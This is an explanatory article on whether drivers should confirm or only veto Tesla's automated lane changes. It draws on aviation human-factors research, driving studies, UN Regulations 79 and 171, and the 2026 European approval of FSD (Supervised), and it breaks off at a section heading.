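Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to business writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One of them, Frederick Taylor, wanted an assistant to read all the reports first and point out anything unusually good or bad, so that the manager could ignore the rest. Engineers borrowed the idea for control rooms in the 1970s, with a computer in the assistant's place.

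When lane changes don't need confirmation, drivers have to spot the bad ones without help. The car announces every lane change in the same way, whether the gap behind is large or nearly gone.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-step scale of automation for remotely operated underwater machines, which later spread to many other fields. At step 1 the human does everything, and at step 10 the machine decides everything and ignores the human. Between steps 5 and 6, the machine goes from needing the human's approval to acting unless the human vetoes.

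| Step | What the machine does | Equivalent in a Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The navigation system tells the driver to keep left |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Navigate on Autopilot with confirmation |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Navigate on Autopilot without confirmation |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | An unconfirmed lane change whose prompt the driver didn't notice |

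Turning off confirmation moves the car from step 5 to step 6 on this scale but leaves it at SAE Level 2, because the two scales measure different things.

At step 6, the time a driver has to veto can vary widely. Ten seconds would be enough to check the mirrors and think, while half a second would effectively make it step 7. Tesla hasn't published how long its drivers get. The car also works at step 6 when it takes an exit, even with confirmation on.

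### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the car proposes 1,000 lane changes, and 20 of them would cut somebody off. The driver is attentive 90% of the time and catches 90% of the bad proposals when attentive. When distracted, the driver keeps a hand on the wheel but does nothing else.

On average, 18 of the 20 bad proposals come while the driver is attentive. The driver stops 16.2 of these and misses 1.8. The other two come while the driver is distracted. In both cases, the car stays in its lane if it must wait for confirmation, but changes lanes if the driver has to veto the change.

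| | Attentive driver misses | Distracted driver allows | Bad lane changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Veto | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Confirmation out of habit | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, the driver has approved so many good proposals that confirming has become a reflex, and the driver catches only half of the bad ones. Confirmation then lets through more than twice as many bad lane changes as the veto. With these numbers, confirmation is safer only if the driver catches at least 79% of the bad proposals before confirming.

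If the driver must confirm each lane change, the car carries out B × a × (1 − c) bad proposals, where B is the number of bad proposals, a is the share of the time the driver is attentive, and c is the share of bad proposals an attentive driver catches. If the driver vetoes instead, the car carries out B × (1 − a × c). If the driver is equally careful in both cases, the difference is B × (1 − a), the number of bad proposals that arrive while the driver is distracted.

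The comparison between 9 and 3.8 is biased against confirmation, though, because it assumes that the confirming driver has grown careless and the vetoing driver hasn't. If months of uneventful lane changes also lower the vetoing driver's catch rate to 50%, the veto lets through 11. Anyone defending the veto on safety grounds would have to show that confirming makes drivers more careless than vetoing does, not just that people confirm by reflex.

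Two other assumptions could change the result:

- A veto has a deadline. If this lowers the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the veto lets through 7.4 bad lane changes instead of 3.8.
- Some distracted drivers may flick the stalk when they hear the reminder chime, without looking up. If they do this half the time, confirmation lets through 2.8 instead of 1.8.

Confirmation also has a downside, because the distracted driver in the example misses 98 of the 980 good lane changes. Most of these misses only mean more time behind a truck, but a few could mean a missed exit.

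### Consent in the cockpit

In the late 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, where the automation acts only after the pilot approves. The main reason was that it kept them in control. When time was short, the workload was high or the task wasn't critical, their preference shifted towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot objects. Passing a slow truck may seem noncritical, unless another car is in the space the driver's car would move into.

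Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point, and many also had trouble overriding it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) reports that more than 75% of the reported override problems came from reprogramming the system, and the rest from taking manual control. Tesla drivers have a similar choice. Grabbing the wheel is easy, but to cancel one lane change and leave everything else running, they have to remember to use the turn signal or the pop-up.

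The pilots' preference doesn't prove that consent works. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested it by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios, each with a different conflict, while responding to air traffic control instructions. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation do things they should have refused.

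Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over how the automation carries out an instruction. An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft is a goal conflict, because nobody can follow it. In the second kind, the instruction makes sense, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an odd way. For instance, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway.

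Pilots were worst at detecting the second kind, and missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected. The closest equivalent in Navigate on Autopilot is the late pass before an exit that Consumer Reports' testers described in 2018. A driver who confirmed that pass was approving only the move out, but also needed to judge whether the car could move back in time for the exit.

Olson attributes such misses partly to how pilots monitor automation. They check the instruments that should change if the system is doing what they expect, so they tend not to look where an unexpected change would appear. Poor displays make this worse. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

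Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts. Drivers who assume that the car has already checked the next lane may also miss conflicts. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection, so telling drivers to be more suspicious may not be enough.

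These results are a good reason to doubt that a person's approval is a reliable safety check, even when the person is a trained professional. They don't favour the veto, because a pilot who misses a conflict when asked to approve an action would presumably also miss it when given the chance to veto. A driver also has a simpler judgement to make than a pilot, mostly whether the next lane is free. But every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, while in the invented example only one proposal in 50 is bad, and a driver who has just approved 49 good ones has little reason to expect a bad one.

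Another simulator result that Olson describes is more relevant to removing a step. Pilots whose system automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for example by trying to troubleshoot the autopilot. Entering the instructions by hand was a chore, but it seems to have kept pilots informed. Moving a stalk takes much less thought than programming a flight computer, so the effect in a car could be smaller.

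### Deciding when to step in

A driver with a veto has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in 1999 with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. Planners at the time wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only when something went wrong. The researchers taught the group the rules of this system and showed them a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. They then told the group that one aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting a climb.

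One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. Asking every crew to announce its next move would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which might have made things worse. The group also considered sending a warning, but nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to act at all.

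Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for the supervisor. Someone who steps in early doesn't have enough evidence to justify it, but someone who waits for the evidence may not have enough time left to fix the problem.

The exercise involved only six people, who looked at still pictures and had no hard time limit. It describes the dilemma clearly but can't show how often supervisors get the timing wrong. Drivers also have an easier decision than controllers, since cancelling a lane change early does little harm, so they can veto on mere suspicion. But a driver who vetoes every doubtful lane change gets little use out of the feature, and may start waiting longer to see whether the car will correct the problem itself. A late veto can mean swerving back into the old lane when the driver behind is already braking.

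Dekker and Woods's distinction between an anomaly and an exception fits the driver's problem well. An anomaly is something unusual in the process, such as a car coming up fast in the next lane. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling it. A fast car behind is no reason to veto if the Tesla has detected it and is going to wait. A driver deciding whether to veto therefore has to work out what the software has detected, while a driver deciding whether to confirm needs to look only at the traffic.

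A driver who cancels as soon as a fast car appears also never learns whether the Tesla would have waited for it. A driver who holds off and gets a scare will probably cancel earlier for a while, then gradually return to waiting. Dekker and Woods expected a similar cycle among air traffic controllers, based on what practitioners told them.

### What driving studies have measured

*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison on a real road, though it measured the cars rather than the drivers' attention. It covers 692 lane changes made by six cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville in autumn 2024, sorted by whether the driver made the change manually, requested it or confirmed it, or the car started it by itself. The paper identifies the cars only by letter, so the results can't be attributed to Tesla or any other manufacturer.

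Car E changed lanes both at the driver's request and on its own. The changes it started on its own were more likely to take a long time. The researchers thought this was to be expected, because the developer has to give the driver time to realise that a lane change is happening. If that was the reason, the developer had built extra time for a veto into the manoeuvre. Car D, which could ask for confirmation, was the fastest at around five seconds, while the others took seven or more. Cars D and E came from different manufacturers, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to confirmation.

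The researchers also examined lane changes that three other cars made in front of another test car less than 100 metres behind. Drivers requested all the assisted lane changes. In one of them, Car A cut in so closely that the following driver braked harder than 3 m/s², which is uncommon on a highway. People in the cars called it unsafe, and the team didn't try to repeat it.

The driver had deliberately requested that lane change, and it went ahead despite the small gap. Mattas and colleagues saw this as possible over-reliance on the system, since the driver should have refused a gap that small. This is only one event, and the testers were placing cars close together on purpose, so an ordinary driver might have been more careful. Still, it is a reminder that a driver can move the stalk without judging the gap.

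In *Supporting appropriate gaze and braking behavior during maneuver confirmation* (2026), Illgner, Miličić and Baumann tested another alternative to explicit confirmation, but for city manoeuvres rather than highway lane changes. Two of the three researchers work for BMW. The participants were 124 BMW employees who did not work on automated driving. They used a driving simulator with a Level 2 system that handled roundabouts, yield signs and traffic lights.

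Some drivers had to confirm each manoeuvre with the accelerator or a button, or the car would stop at the line. For the others, the car went ahead once an experimenter judged that they had looked in the required directions and the way was clear. Twice, this automatic version set off even though another vehicle had right of way, and both times the driver intervened in time.

That is the best evidence here that people can veto effectively, but the design left out the drivers critics of the veto worry about most, those who haven't checked the traffic. The car moved off by itself only if the driver had just looked at the relevant traffic, whereas Tesla's 2019 release required only hands on the wheel. The simulator would also have braked if a driver didn't respond, and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

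The study also showed how the cost of intervening affects drivers. In situations where slowing down was wise but not essential, such as passing pedestrians beside a crosswalk, the researchers counted how often people braked:

| Effect of braking on the system | All drivers | Drivers with the automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Braking switches it off | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Braking leaves it on | 25.3% | 24.6% |

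In a study by Illgner and colleagues, drivers in general braked more often when braking did not switch the system off, but the difference between the automatic version and the other was not statistically significant. This does not establish their conclusion that the automatic version benefits in particular from letting drivers brake this way.

A survey of 1,260 car owners supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group whose ratings favour cars that need the driver's approval to change lanes, showed owners videos of highway driving. In one, their car was passing a pickup whose trailer kept weaving. Owners whose systems stay on when they steer within the lane were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep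 drivers engaged* (2024). Tesla's Autopilot was among the systems that switch off when the driver steers. An IIHS researcher suggested that drivers may hesitate to intervene because it is "a pain" to keep reactivating the system.

These were survey answers, not observed behaviour, and the cars differed in other ways. The finding still matters for a veto. Steering and braking are the most natural ways for a Tesla driver to stop a lane change, but they are also the most annoying because they turn off Autosteer and the driver has to turn it back on.

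In the simulator study *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) had the same drivers overtake a slow vehicle manually, by taking back control from the automation, and by using the indicator to start an automated overtake. The drivers generally preferred using the indicator. The car never started an overtake by itself, so the study can't show what happens when the driver has only a veto.

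Other research makes it doubtful that drivers will be watching when they need to veto a lane change. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier work showing that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at safety-critical areas. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) cites a study in which drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which may help them stay attentive, so the hands-off results don't apply exactly.

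A driver who suddenly grabs the wheel to stop a lane change may have trouble steering steadily. People normally steer where they look, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automatic steering breaks this link. In an earlier experiment it cites, drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less stably than those who had been steering all along.

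### The case for dropping the confirmation

Confirmation is supposed to make drivers check traffic, but it can distract them from it because they have to read each proposal on a screen. Nearly all the proposals are presumably fine, so drivers get into the habit of accepting them without checking. Illgner and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who confirmed lane changes on a touchscreen monitored less than those who confirmed them by a natural action such as steering. In other research they cite, drivers preferred the car to change lanes without explicit confirmation, as long as the drivers were attentive.

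This is a serious argument, and the pilot experiments support part of it, but it fits Tesla's design badly. Tesla drivers confirm with the turn-signal stalk, which is much closer to an ordinary driving action than pressing a touchscreen button. Turning off confirmation also doesn't remove the reason to look at the screen, because the car announces upcoming lane changes there. Drivers who want to use their veto still have to read those announcements, and only drivers who have stopped supervising can ignore them.

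There are also gentler ways to reduce the number of prompts. A driver can choose the Mild setting or turn off speed-based lane changes, and Tesla could suggest fewer passes that save only a few seconds. Fewer prompts would make a habit less likely to form, and the car would still stay in its lane if a distracted driver didn't respond.

As the software improves, drivers see fewer bad lane changes and have less reason to look for the next one. Mütze, who works on automation at the European Transport Safety Council, points out that a system that keeps failing would keep its driver alert, while one that works nearly all the time encourages over-reliance. Inattention weakens both confirmation and veto, but only the veto fails completely when the driver stops looking, because the car changes lanes unless the driver intervenes.

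For an attentive driver, vetoing may differ little from confirming, and it is more convenient. But Consumer Reports' testers, who were attentive, found supervising unconfirmed lane changes harder than changing lanes themselves. For a distracted driver, confirmation is clearly safer unless the driver approves by reflex. The evidence doesn't show how common reflexive approval is among Tesla owners, and in the worked example its frequency is enough to reverse the result.

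### Confirming with a glance

Drivers can also consent to a lane change by checking the mirror. BMW brought this to production cars with the 5 Series it launched in 2023, which can propose a lane change on the highway and wait for the driver to look at the door mirror. This is still step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the car stays in its lane if the driver doesn't look. Unlike moving a stalk, a mirror check requires the driver to look towards traffic in the lane the car would enter.

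Illgner and colleagues looked for a natural signal of this kind in their simulator, using eye-tracking data from some of the drivers. In the automatic version, when drivers were happy to go ahead, the share looking towards the path the car was about to take rose by about 6.5 percentage points a second around the moment the car started. When the car started against their wishes, that share fell by about 6.6 points a second as they looked towards the hazard. A camera might therefore be able to distinguish agreement from alarm without the driver doing anything extra.

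On a highway, danger often comes from behind, so the car would need to detect a mirror glance before accepting a look at the new lane as consent. It could also mistake an idle glance for consent, which is one reason Illgner and colleagues want drivers to be able to brake without switching the system off. Even a driver who is looking may not act. Mütze quotes IIHS on drivers who see danger developing but don't intervene because they wrongly believe the system will handle it.

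A camera could also make a veto safer by allowing unconfirmed lane changes only while the driver is paying attention. In the worked example, a perfect camera would block both bad lane changes that a distracted driver lets through, cutting the veto's total from 3.8 to 1.8, the same as confirmation. If the camera recognised distraction only half the time, the total would be 2.8.

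## Where must a driver still confirm a lane change?

In Europe, drivers who use Navigate on Autopilot must still confirm every lane change. US federal rules have never required this, so Tesla could let American owners turn confirmation off in April 2019 without asking a regulator. Under the UN vehicle regulations that European countries apply, authorities then had no ordinary way to approve a car that chose its own lane changes. The rules have since loosened, and by late 2026 at least 11 EU countries had approved Tesla's newer system, FSD (Supervised), which does choose its own lane changes. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

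### Approval before sale

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, points out this difference in explaining its approval of FSD. It also warns that Tesla's American and European software aren't directly comparable.

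Musk had told investors that the option to change lanes without confirmation depended on regulators' approval, but the United States did not require federal approval. NHTSA could act only after a feature's release, as it did with the Autosteer recall in 2023.

Prior approval gives a regulator something close to the evidence of safety before sale that Consumer Reports demanded in 2019. The public doesn't necessarily see that evidence, because RDW withholds some of what manufacturers submit to protect commercially sensitive information.

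### The categories in Regulation 79

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. Its third series of amendments took effect on 16 October 2018, ten days before Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot in the United States. The regulation sorts automatic steering functions into lettered categories, and four of them matter here:

| Category | What the system does | Closest Tesla function | Could authorities approve it in April 2019? |
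|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Helps keep the car in its lane | Autosteer | Yes |
| C | Changes lanes when the driver commands it | Auto Lane Change | Yes |
| D | Proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm | Navigate on Autopilot with confirmation | No |
| E | Decides on lane changes and makes them without further commands | Navigate on Autopilot without confirmation | No |

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) left Categories D and E out of its scope "until specific provisions are introduced", so authorities had no requirements against which to test systems in those categories.

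The exclusion of Category D is surprising because Tesla offered Navigate on Autopilot in Europe. Tesla could probably do so because a driver who confirms with the turn signal also gives the command that Category C requires, so the car's proposal counts only as advice on a screen.

Tesla's current Model S manual for Ireland fits this reading. As in the American manual, Tesla tells drivers to confirm each proposed lane change with the turn signal or the Autopilot stalk, but the Irish manual lists no setting for turning confirmation off.

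Two details fit less well, because pulling the Autopilot stalk isn't the same as operating the turn signal, and the manual describes the car signalling for an exit by itself. Tesla cautions that the feature may vary by market and car, so the manual isn't proof of what every European Tesla does.

### Three seconds to change your mind

Regulation 79 also sets the timing of a Category C lane change in a passenger car:

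1. The driver switches on the turn signal.
2. The car may start moving sideways after one second.
3. Its front tyre may reach the lane marking no sooner than three seconds after the driver signalled, and no later than five.
4. The rear wheels must be fully across less than five seconds after that.

The driver can cancel the lane change with the turn signal at any time, or override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift five kilograms. The car has to abandon the lane change if the driver isn't holding the wheel when the tyre reaches the lane marking, or if the tyre hasn't reached it within five seconds.

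A European driver has at least three seconds to reconsider a lane change they requested. Tesla doesn't promise that minimum to American drivers who can cancel a lane change but aren't asked to confirm it.

Because of the five-second limit, if a gap opens six seconds after the driver signals, the car has already canceled the lane change and the driver has to start again.

The function is also off by default each time the driver starts the car. It may operate only on divided roads that have at least two lanes in the direction of travel and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car must verify this in at least two independent ways, such as with a map and a camera.

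### The gap behind

Consumer Reports' testers complained that their Tesla pulled out in front of faster cars. Under Regulation 79, a Category C system must not begin crossing the line if a car approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind. The researchers who studied Interstate 24 near Nashville also considered that level of braking uncommon on a highway.

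The smallest permitted gap is:

S = (r − v) × b + (r − v)² ÷ (2a) + v × g

Here r is the speed of the approaching car and v the speed of the car changing lanes, both in metres per second. The regulation fixes the other values:

- b = 0.4 seconds, the time before the approaching driver starts to brake
- a = 3 m/s², the rate at which that driver brakes
- g = 1 second, the gap that must remain afterwards.

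Suppose a Tesla is stuck behind a truck at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) while another car approaches in the left lane at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), which is 13.9 m/s faster. The other car gains 5.6 metres before its driver brakes and another 32.2 metres while slowing to the Tesla's speed. A one-second gap must then remain, which is 22.2 metres at that speed. The Tesla must therefore stay in its lane if the other car is less than about 60 metres behind when the lane change would begin.

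But the Tesla's tyre can't reach the line until three seconds after the driver signals, and in that time the other car gains about 42 metres. The other car has to be at least 102 metres back when the driver signals, or the gap will be too small by the time the Tesla is ready to move.

The formula has one large hole. It treats any approaching car as going no faster than 130 km/h, although some stretches of German autobahn have no speed limit. The last column removes that cap:

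| Speed of the Tesla | Speed of the approaching car | Gap the regulation requires | Gap without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 28 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 130 km/h | 43 m | 43 m |
| 80 km/h | 130 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 160 km/h | 43 m | 81 m |
| 80 km/h | 200 km/h | 60 m | 221 m |

In the last case, a Tesla could legally pull out 60 metres ahead of a car doing 200 km/h. If the Tesla stayed at 80 km/h, the other driver would have to brake at about 12 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. The only real protection here is the Tesla's driver, who has to check the mirror before signalling.

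### Can the sensors see that far?

The manufacturer must declare how far behind the car its system can detect an approaching vehicle, and that distance must be at least 55 metres. Testers check it with a motorcycle, which is harder to detect than a car. Each time the car starts, the system may not change lanes until it has detected a moving object farther away than the declared distance. It must also recognise when dirt or snow is blocking a sensor.

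Of the Tesla sensors that cover the area behind the car, only the fender cameras, with a range of about 100 metres, meet the requirement on paper. They could cover the 60 metres in the example, but not the 102 metres at the moment the driver signals or the 221 metres for the fastest car. The 100-metre figure is unofficial, so Tesla may have declared a different distance to the authorities.

A shorter detection range also raises the minimum speed at which the car may normally change lanes, because a slow car needs more warning of fast traffic. The regulation's formula gives a minimum speed of about 85 km/h for the shortest permitted range, 55 metres, and about 53 km/h for a range of 100 metres. The car may change lanes at a lower speed if it has already detected a vehicle within range in the next lane and the gap is large enough.

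Carmakers found the gap rule too strict for dense traffic. If cars travel at 100 km/h, one second apart, the gaps between them are 28 metres long. A Tesla moving into one would need all 28 metres behind it, leaving no room for the car itself. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal to let each manufacturer write its own formula because the existing one required gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. According to the site's *UN R79* (2021), the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations later adopted a "tolerance factor" for these situations.

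The United States had no comparable rule when Tesla dropped the confirmation requirement. Such a rule would have given Consumer Reports and Tesla a common standard to use when they disagreed about the system's lane changes, though it wouldn't have guaranteed that the lane changes were good.

### Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems as a whole. It was meant to fill the gap that Regulation 79 had left for more capable systems. It distinguishes three ways for a lane change or other manoeuvre to begin, and in each case the car must not have detected that the driver is disengaged:

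- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands it without a prompt.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes it and the driver agrees.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the driver must get "sufficient notice to react".

The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres that seem to address Consumer Reports' criticisms. A system must have a justifiable reason for each manoeuvre it proposes, and must not propose one if it detects that others would have to brake unreasonably. It should also aim not to propose anything that breaks traffic rules, such as an illegal pass on the right. Even after the driver confirms, the car must check that the way is clear and that the reason for moving still exists.

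Under these requirements, the driver's approval is only one of several checks. That makes sense because the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiments often approved things they should have refused.

The original text contains only the word "(Reserved)" where the specific requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres should be. It also doesn't define "sufficient notice" in seconds. The manufacturer has to show the approval authority that a driver would have time to intervene, so how long the driver has to veto a manoeuvre depends on the design and on the authority's judgement.

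Later amendments went further:

| Version | Status | Lane changes without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since September 2024 | Mentioned, but with no specific requirements |
| 01 series | Proposed in December 2024 and later adopted | Enabled |
| 02 series | Sent to a vote in June 2026 | Extended to roads other than highways and to driving with hands off the wheel |

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes the 01 series as enabling system-initiated manoeuvres, "hands-off" driving, or both. But GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the World Forum then voted 41 to 0 for a supplement that removed references to such manoeuvres, because the responsible task force hadn't yet proposed approving them. The removal probably applied only to the original text, since the 01 series existed partly to allow system-initiated manoeuvres.

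When the working party on automated vehicles discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair didn't answer that question, replying instead that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to repair safety problems. Norway's representative worried that combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The working party adopted the draft despite these objections.

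Norway's concern is reasonable. A driver who neither holds the wheel nor approves lane changes has nothing left to do but watch, and the regulation's own introduction warns that drivers supervise a system less as it improves.

### How FSD reached Europe

RDW approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, before the vote on the 02 series. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had documented compliance with more than 400 requirements, under Regulation 171 and exemptions based on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which the EU has no common rules yet. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other member states could choose to recognise it.

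The exemptions presumably covered what the 02 series would add, such as lane changes in cities and with hands off the wheel. It wasn't clear to outsiders which parts relied on exemptions. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked RDW which parts it had approved under the 01 series and how far it had relied on the coming rules.

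The Dutch approval relies on driver monitoring instead of confirmation. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns an inattentive driver and, if that continues, temporarily locks them out of the system. This monitoring is much stricter than Tesla's 2019 check for hands on the wheel, but it still can't detect whether a driver looking at the road has noticed a car coming up behind.

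RDW notes that BMW also has such an approval, for hands-off motorway driving combined with an automated lane change, and that Ford received an Article 39 approval for its hands-off system, BlueCruise.

### The Dutch evidence

RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and 1.8 million kilometres of European driving data. RDW compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that didn't have it. This is a better comparison than Tesla's old one between Autopilot and the average American car, because the vehicles were similar.

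The explanation followed a dispute over Tesla's safety statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation which found that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators self-published statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW responded that it had checked Tesla's data and hadn't relied on them alone.

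When RDW issued the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote only that the system was "at least as safe".

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the 5% standard applied earlier to Tesla's 2019 tests, no incidents over that distance would rule out a rate above one per 8 million kilometres. That would be a good result for ordinary collisions, but RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or specify whether FSD was on for the whole distance. However, it now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so it should notice a problem sooner.

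### Why Tesla changed the name

On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, because the system doesn't take over all of the driving. In September, during talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, Tesla had offered to rename it Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the change as part of a deal in which Germany would support approval across the EU.

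The introduction to Regulation 171 gave Germany's objection some support, because it advises manufacturers not to market a system with terms that national authorities have found misleading. In the United States, Tesla still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Lambert also noticed that the new German web page was otherwise mostly a translation of the American one and still ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

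The deal also covered speed. The first Dutch version let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cap of 10% in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the margin also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. The original text of Regulation 171 bars a default setting above the limit, and a margin that the driver must choose again on every trip is arguably no longer a default.

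The RDW notice on these changes confirms that the new name will appear on the car's display and in its manual. A better name may help a new owner understand that they have to supervise the car, but it will not help a driver whose attention drifts after months of uneventful lane changes.

### The vote in December

Ten EU countries had approved the system by early November, and Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported Finland's approval on 11 November, making it the eleventh. For EU-wide approval, Tesla needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

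The responsible committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July but announced on 4 December that France would vote for it (Loupia, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*, 2026). Italy has also promised its support. If every country that has approved the system votes for it as well, Germany, France and Italy would bring the total to about 14. Those three have nearly half the EU's population, so Tesla may find it harder to win over the last country or two than to meet the population requirement.

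The conditions might remain even after a favourable vote. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before it gets EU-wide approval.

Drivers of older or cheaper European Teslas must still confirm Navigate on Autopilot's lane changes with the turn signal or stalk. RDW's approval covers a different system and doesn't remove this requirement for owners without that system.

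### The American insurers' standard

In the United States, the clearest demand for confirmation is a voluntary standard from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in March 2024, and it gives a good rating only to systems that require the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change.

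IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) presents driver confirmation of lane changes as a way to keep drivers involved in decisions. IIHS argues similarly that physical involvement in steering can help keep a driver's mind from wandering. The announcement includes no measurement of how much confirmation helps.

IIHS engineers repeat each test several times, on a closed track where possible. On public roads, a second employee sits in the passenger seat to watch the traffic and the car's systems. For lane changes, the engineers check whether the car will move over without any input from the driver, but they don't grade how well it chooses the gap.

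Of the 14 systems in the first round, 12 scored good for lane changes. The two that scored poor were General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's FSD. The scores here come from the ratings table published by IIHS:

| System | Lane changes | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
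| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Poor | Good | Marginal |
| Lexus Teammate | Good | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |

Both Tesla systems ran in a Model 3 with software version 2023.7.10, which predates the December 2023 recall. The table listed no newer Tesla result in January 2026, so these scores don't describe Tesla's current driver monitoring.

Confirmation counts for only part of the rating. Super Cruise failed on lane changes and still came out ahead of Autopilot, which passed.

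IIHS found that only Super Cruise and FSD changed lanes without driver input, but Navigate on Autopilot also does so once an American owner turns confirmation off. IIHS therefore most likely gave Autopilot its good score after testing it without that feature, or with confirmation left on. The same car would fail the requirement with confirmation off.

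## What happened to the driver's role after 2019?

Tesla never removed driver confirmation from Navigate on Autopilot. As of late 2026, American cars with the feature still require the driver to approve each lane change unless the owner has turned that setting off. But starting in 2020, Tesla built a second system, now called FSD (Supervised), that changes lanes without confirmation and has no setting to require it. Since early 2026, most Americans who buy a new Tesla have had to subscribe to FSD if they want the car to steer itself. In Tesla's driverless robotaxis, nobody on board can approve or refuse a lane change.

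### City streets, 2020

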